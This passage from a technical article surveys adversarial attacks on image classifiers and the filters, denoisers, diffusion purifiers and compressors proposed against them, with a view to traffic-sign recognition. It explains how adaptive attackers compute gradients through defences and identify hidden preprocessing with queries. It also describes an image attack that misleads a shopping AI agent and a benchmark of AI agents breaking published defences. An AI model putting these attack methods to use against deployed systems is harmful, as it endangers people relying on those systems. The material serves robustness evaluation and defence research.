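One of the six was a set of five image transformations for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, rounding, JPEG compression, total variation denoising, and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The developers had reported more than 60% accuracy for the best of them, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result. They then used EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG, and both methods against total variation denoising and quilting, which are random and non-differentiable. Against the strongest defence,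 accuracy fell to 0% and the classifier gave every image the label the attacker had chosen. The size of the perturbation is uncertain, because the paper's text gives a typical change of 0.05, or 13 grey levels, but its summary table gives a tenth of that.

Median filtering was not among the five transformations. It should be easier to attack than quilting, because it involves no randomness and an attacker can compute gradients through it.

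A test from November 2026 gives a similar result for a much newer kind of model. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks the requested product from five photographs. The attacker could change one photograph by up to 64 grey levels. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on 24 of 60 pages (40.0%) when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but on only 5 (8.3%) when the attacker used BPDA to compute the perturbation through it. Adding random noise did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%.

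The sample is small and the perturbations are large, so these percentages don't apply to a sign classifier. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier test on the same family of models, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. An attack computed through the compression succeeded 53.3% of the time, so JPEG still gave some protection.

### Automating the adaptive test

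*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many well-regarded models did much worse under AutoAttack. However, an expert usually has to design the attack on an unfamiliar filter.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can break defences. It contains 51 defence implementations from published research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images. The agent works in four stages, and the counts below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the research code.

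| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through the whole system | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Break the defence with a many-step attack | 11 |

When an agent could run a defence but not get gradients from it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth approximation. Some agents got gradients that didn't help the attack and never found a fix. In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that several agents together broke 37% of the research-code defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research-code defences.

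Those models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version, so an automated attack is a reasonable first test for anyone who proposes a filter. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to write new attacks on language models, argues that such attacks should be the minimum standard for testing defences. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. None of the agents in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

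### How realistic is this attacker?

The main objection to adaptive tests is that few real attackers work this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial attacks low priority. They want researchers to describe attackers precisely and to count what an attack costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, where there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has ever used gradients.

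This is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences that only stop gradient attacks, but it does little to justify a median filter, because smoothing can't repair the damage from simple tactics such as paint and stickers. The filter is most useful against an attacker who runs a standard attack program on the unfiltered classifier and never tests the result on the real system.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret. They think a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the network's design and training method and let the attacker query the network. They also reject limits on computing time, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one is no less successful.

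*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how much hiding the filter from the attacker protects a classifier. The attacker sees only the final label. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that one such attack needed to make an ImageNet network give any wrong label.

| Step before the classifier | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
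|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned denoiser (SwinIR) | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Attackers who did not know about the filter produced perturbations roughly three to seven times as large as they did with no filter. They waste many queries on changes that the filter removes. In tests with resizing and JPEG, extra queries did not close the gap, because progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries. Once the attacker knew the filter, only the learned denoiser still helped. JPEG even made the network easier to fool than it was with no filter.

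The filter is also hard to keep secret. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one grey level in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. The attacker then guesses a filter and alters both images in ways that this filter would undo. If both images keep their labels in repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On publicly hosted models, the method took about 50 queries to identify a common resizing step, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resizing step. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try it on a median filter, but suitable alterations are easy to find. For example, brightening a pixel that is already the brightest in every window containing it leaves the filter's output unchanged.

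An attacker can also prepare for a range of filters without knowing which one is in use. Lin and colleagues tested this on a model answering questions about text in photographs, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. When the filter was JPEG at quality 20, the model's accuracy was 70.6% against perturbations built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 58.5% after they added a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95. A fair test of a secret filter would therefore include an attacker who prepares for many filters and one who uses queries to identify the one in use.

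**The attacker has few queries.** *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log queries and can slow down or block a suspicious user. With a limit of 100 queries, an attacker would have about 30 left after identifying a JPEG setting, far too few for an attack that needs thousands. But the attacker needs to identify the setting only once, however many images follow. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes targeted attacks on Google's commercial image-labelling service under restricted access.

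Query limits protect a car less well than a website. Someone who owns the same model of car can show its camera any number of signs unobserved. Perturbations that transfer from a substitute network need no queries to the target. Morgulis and colleagues fooled a production car this way, although they had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work. To test the value of a query limit, researchers can plot the attack's success against the number of queries, including those used to identify the filter. The curve should start at zero queries with a transfer attack computed through a likely filter.

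Printing destroys very faint patterns, so a physical attack needs stronger ones. This helps defenders because people can notice the attack more easily. It doesn't help the filter much, because smoothing already handles faint patterns best, and the patterns that survive printing are larger and stronger.

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how well an attack works on the road, and can be too high or too low. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed, but one that worked every time came from a paper that had reported less than 20% success on unfamiliar models. To separate the effect of printing from that of the filter, researchers would have to optimize the pattern against both the filter and a range of simulated views, print it, film the sign from a moving car, and run the same footage through the classifier with and without the filter. They would also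 need footage of an unaltered sign, since the filter itself may cause errors when the sign is far away.

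## Learned denoisers and generative purification

When Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini tested filters against attackers who knew the filter, only a learned denoiser still made the attack harder. A learned denoiser is a neural network trained on many images, so it can keep the edge of a digit while removing a faint grain of similar strength, whereas a hand-made filter applies one fixed rule everywhere. Learned denoisers restore many more correct labels than median filters in some static tests, but researchers needed several years to find out how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

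### Training on attacked and clean pairs

The simplest kind of denoiser learns from examples:

1. Compute perturbations for a large set of clean images, using several attacks.
2. Pass each attacked image through the denoiser, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.
3. Compare the result with the clean original, and adjust the denoiser's weights to shrink the difference.
4. Freeze the denoiser and place it in front of the classifier.

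Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that average pixel error, the obvious measure for step 3, works badly. They trained a denoiser to reduce this error on 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. At ε = 16 grey levels, it removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier did no better than before.

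The small error that remains grows as it passes through the network. Liao and colleagues measured this growth by comparing what each layer computes for the clean image x and for the denoised one x̂:

Eₗ = size(fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)) / size(fₗ(x))

Here fₗ is the output of layer l. For the denoised images, this relative error rose from layer to layer until it was close to that of attacked images with no denoising. Because the growth compounds, a 1% error that grew by 40% at each of ten layers would reach 29%. The error from random noise, whose effects mostly cancel out, grew much less.

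Liao and colleagues therefore trained a "guided" denoiser to minimise the difference in the classifier's logits rather than in the pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for Inception v3. The transferred attacks came from a network not used in training.

| Defence | Clean | Static, ε = 4 | Static, ε = 16 | Transferred, ε = 4 | Transferred, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
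| Pixel-trained denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

The guided denoiser lowers clean accuracy by only half a point. Its output images differ more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images do, so it adds changes of its own that push the classifier towards the right label, as well as removing the perturbation. A version of this method scored 95.3% and won the 2017 contest in which Berdibekov's median filter finished fourth with 91.2%.

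Liao and colleagues call some of these attacks white-box, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini computed gradients through the denoiser and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Label leaking can also make a learned denoiser look better in static tests than it is. FGSM usually computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A denoiser trained on thousands of such perturbations could learn to infer the label from them. Zhang and colleagues' denoiser raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM from 8.3% to 94.6%, although removing the perturbations perfectly would have raised it only to 89.6%, the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Label leaking may explain the difference.

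*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a denoiser built from transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of an image, and gives it both the pixels and their wavelet components. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser brought accuracy under four gradient attacks to 69–75% with the original classifier and 83–84% with the classifier retrained on denoised images. The paper reports no adaptive attack and no accuracy on clean images with the denoiser in place.

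### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images step by step, which lets it turn pure noise into a new picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses one to rebuild attacked images. The method, DiffPure, works with an existing classifier. It is trained without attacked images, so it can't learn to read labels from perturbations.

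DiffPure first mixes the received image x′ with random noise n, which has a standard deviation of 1:

xₜ = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

The number α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise time t increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little randomness at each one. The classifier then labels the result.

Suppose α = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 grey levels, and a perturbation of 8 grey levels shrinks to 7.6. In a single pixel, the noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation. But across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 7.6 × √3,072 ≈ 421 grey levels, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only about 40. The pattern therefore remains in the noisy image and disappears only if the diffusion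 model leaves it out when rebuilding the picture, so an adaptive attacker can try to find a perturbation that the model keeps.

Lee and Kim (2023) write in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too much noise can remove the content of the picture and too little can leave the perturbation. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise time from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under an attack that combined BPDA with averaging over random draws rose from 77.4% to 81.4%.

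Too much noise can also make the model rebuild the wrong object. For example, the model might turn a faint "50" on a distant speed-limit sign into a crisp "60". That could be worse than a blurred sign, because the classifier would probably assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design reached 65.2% without extra training images. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 67.8% clean accuracy and 40.9% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255.

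### Why the early figures were too high

To attack a purifier properly, an attacker has to trace the gradient back through every denoising step. The usual method stores every intermediate result, which soon fills a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This uses less memory, but small errors in the estimate can send the attack in the wrong direction. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists two further obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode across the denoising steps, and the purifier's randomness.

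*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) solves the memory problem with checkpointing. The program stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recalculates each step as it works backward to compute the gradient. This takes about twice as long but gives the exact gradient. The table compares robust accuracy under the earlier attacks and under MEFA. The energy-based purifier, an older type, adjusts an image over 1,500 random steps to make it more typical of the purifier's training data.

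| Purifier | Images and ε | Approximate gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 22% is about 14% to 30%. The CIFAR-10 results, from 510 images, leave little doubt about the direction of the effect.

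BPDA was an even weaker attack than the approximate gradients. It left DiffPure with 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although it had broken JPEG compression and several other filters. A purifier changes the image over many random steps, so BPDA's simple stand-in for the purifier gives the attack poor directions. A developer who tested a purifier with BPDA in good faith could report twice its true robustness.

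When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, and they suggested that randomness makes the system more robust. But under an attack that uses exact gradients, the random version's accuracy is 42.8%, close to the result without randomness. Much of the apparent benefit may have come from AutoAttack handling random steps poorly.

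Randomness also makes the measured accuracy depend on how the tester scores repeated draws. Suppose that a purified image gets the right label in 60% of random draws. With one draw, the image counts as correct 60% of the time, and with a majority vote over 50 draws, about 90% of the time. If the tester makes ten draws and declares the attack successful at the first error, the image counts as correct only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

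Du and colleagues found that such choices had distorted results in both directions. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged the classifier's output over 50 draws, they got 61.6%. They warn that counting an attack as successful at the first wrong draw can exaggerate its success. For the attack itself, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws at every step.

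### Purifiers from 2026

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and then guides the reconstruction. At each early step, it pulls the image towards a target close, but not identical, to the received image, which keeps the content from drifting. It stops this guidance before the last steps. When the guidance continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation too. Blending a filtered image with the received one also risks restoring the perturbation.

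*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The network reconstructs perturbed images less accurately, even when the perturbation is too subtle to see. The purifier therefore changes the pixels in small gradient steps that lower the reconstruction error, a method similar to PGD but used for defense. The best version also trains the network with a classification loss.

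The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. "Averaged PGD" is PGD with gradients averaged over random draws. The last row shows an adversarially trained network from 2021 that Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison.

| Defence | Clean | Averaged PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds of purification | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
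| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |
| Adversarial training, no purifier | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

Three purifiers score well above adversarial training under AutoAttack but below it under averaged PGD. Each attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is the one to use. By that measure, the best purifier scores 62.1% and the adversarially trained network 63.4%.

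Even 62.1% may be too high. It comes from the developers' own attack on AMRM-Pure, which runs an optimisation for every image, and standard attacks are an unreliable test of such defences. DiffPure's score fell by nearly 28 points between its first evaluation and Du and colleagues' test four years later.

The papers on these purifiers contain no results on traffic signs. The closest test uses SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, which also requires telling digits apart. AMRM-Pure's best version gave 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 55.9% on attacked ones, compared with 93.9% and 39.7% for DiffPure.

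A purifier for signs would also need training on signs. Du and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on food photographs to purify CIFAR-10 images. With 50 draws per image, clean accuracy was 82.8%, but robust accuracy was only 7.7%. A model trained on a collection that included CIFAR-10 pictures reached 37.9% robust accuracy.

### Compression that fills in detail

A learned compressor uses one network to reduce the image to a short code and another to rebuild it. Developers can train the second network to invent plausible texture where the code holds none. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such realism makes an attack harder. They call an image realistic if it looks like a natural photograph, even if it differs from the original.

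One study used CRDR, a compressor with a realism setting, and attacked 5,000 ImageNet images using projected gradient descent (PGD), with gradients computed through the whole system, including the compressor. The table shows accuracy after 400 PGD steps.

| Compression | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

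Some of the gain at high realism arises because the classifier does better on natural-looking pictures. But the realistic version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack at 4/255, 31% compared with 17%. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented texture hides the perturbation and that realistic pictures are closer to the classifier's training images.

The measured accuracy depends heavily on the number of attack steps. With 10 steps instead of 400, the realistic version appeared to keep 36.1% accuracy at 4/255. Räber and colleagues used a similar ten-step result, 35.9%, to argue that compression is about as robust as diffusion. The 400-step result is close to the 22% that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure on a different set of images, but it doesn't support the comparison with the stronger purifiers.

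Another compressor, Hyperprior, is a clear example of gradient masking. It seemed to keep 78.9% accuracy under the 400-step attack at 4/255. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave almost the same result, so the gradients contained no useful information. When Räber and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients for the attack, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

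### A majority vote with a guarantee

The accuracies so far depend on which attack the researchers tried. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead gives a proof for each image:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Denoise and classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy, denoised copy gets that label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below

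R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%.

The proof works because a perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap too much for the vote to change completely. In the worst case, a perturbation of size r lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r = R.

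Suppose σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 930 of 1,000 copies of a stop sign get the label "stop". Allowing for chance, p is almost certainly at least 90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A perturbation of size 0.2 could lower the share of "stop" votes to 68% at worst, so "stop" would still win.

A radius of 0.32 is small. For a 32 × 32 colour image, it covers a change of about 1.5 grey levels to every value, while an attack at ε = 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74. A sticker is far outside the guarantee. Adding more noise increases σ, which enlarges the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. A better denoiser raises p and therefore the radius, but the proof holds for any denoiser and covers adaptive attackers. DiffPure with a single random draw has no such guarantee.

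### Adversarial training as the alternative

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the image. Training takes a lot of compute because it requires generating attacks throughout, but classifying an image afterwards takes no longer. The trained classifier usually has no hidden or random steps, so standard attacks test its robustness more reliably.

The main weakness of adversarial training is that it protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. In a comparison that Nie and colleagues cite, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under that type of attack, but 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under one that bends the image slightly. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same tests. The attacks on DiffPure used approximate gradients, so its scores are probably too high, but a purifier still has the advantage of not depending on one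 type of attack.

The 2021 network in the earlier table is also no longer a strong baseline. By 2024, the leading adversarially trained models on RobustBench reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy of nearly 94%. Their robust accuracy is more than ten points above the best purifier's result under averaged PGD, and their clean accuracy is slightly higher.

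Combining purification with adversarial training does not reliably help. Räber and colleagues placed their realistic compressor in front of the top 11 models they took from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack, but their test used the same approximate gradients and would have to be repeated with exact ones.

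### Time on the road

A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and the car must also find and classify the signs in that time. The table shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels while each method processes one image. It uses a blur in place of a small median filter, which should also take well under a millisecond. The hardware and image sizes vary, so only large differences between the methods matter.

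| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, Mukta and colleagues | 0.15 ms | 2 mm |
| Trained denoiser, Zhang and colleagues | 3.5 ms | 5 cm |
| Learned compression, Räber and colleagues | 15 ms | 21 cm |
| NADD | 1.08 s | 15 m |
| DiffPure | 4.13 s | 57 m |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 47 s | 650 m |

Nguyen and colleagues measured the last three times on an H100, a graphics processor built for data centres, and a car's computer would probably be slower. NADD's 1.08 seconds is longer than 30 camera frames, though they describe it as viable for real-time use. A car could purify one picture of each sign instead of every frame. But Eykholt and colleagues began filming their stop sign from 76 metres away, and the car would cover three quarters of that distance before DiffPure finished.

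Purification can be slow even on small images. Dou and colleagues timed purifiers on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, which are the same size as many sign crops. DiffPure took 12.4 seconds per batch, and AMRM-Pure's best version took 29.7. Denoised smoothing is slow even with a fast denoiser, since 1,000 copies at 3.5 milliseconds each take 3.5 seconds if the computer processes them one at a time.

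Of the corrections in the table, only the blur, the trained denoiser and learned compression can finish within the time of one frame. The trained denoiser's figures do not come from an adaptive test, and compression lowers clean accuracy considerably. An adversarially trained classifier takes no longer to run than an ordinary one of the same size, but the leading models of this kind are very large and may be too slow for a car.
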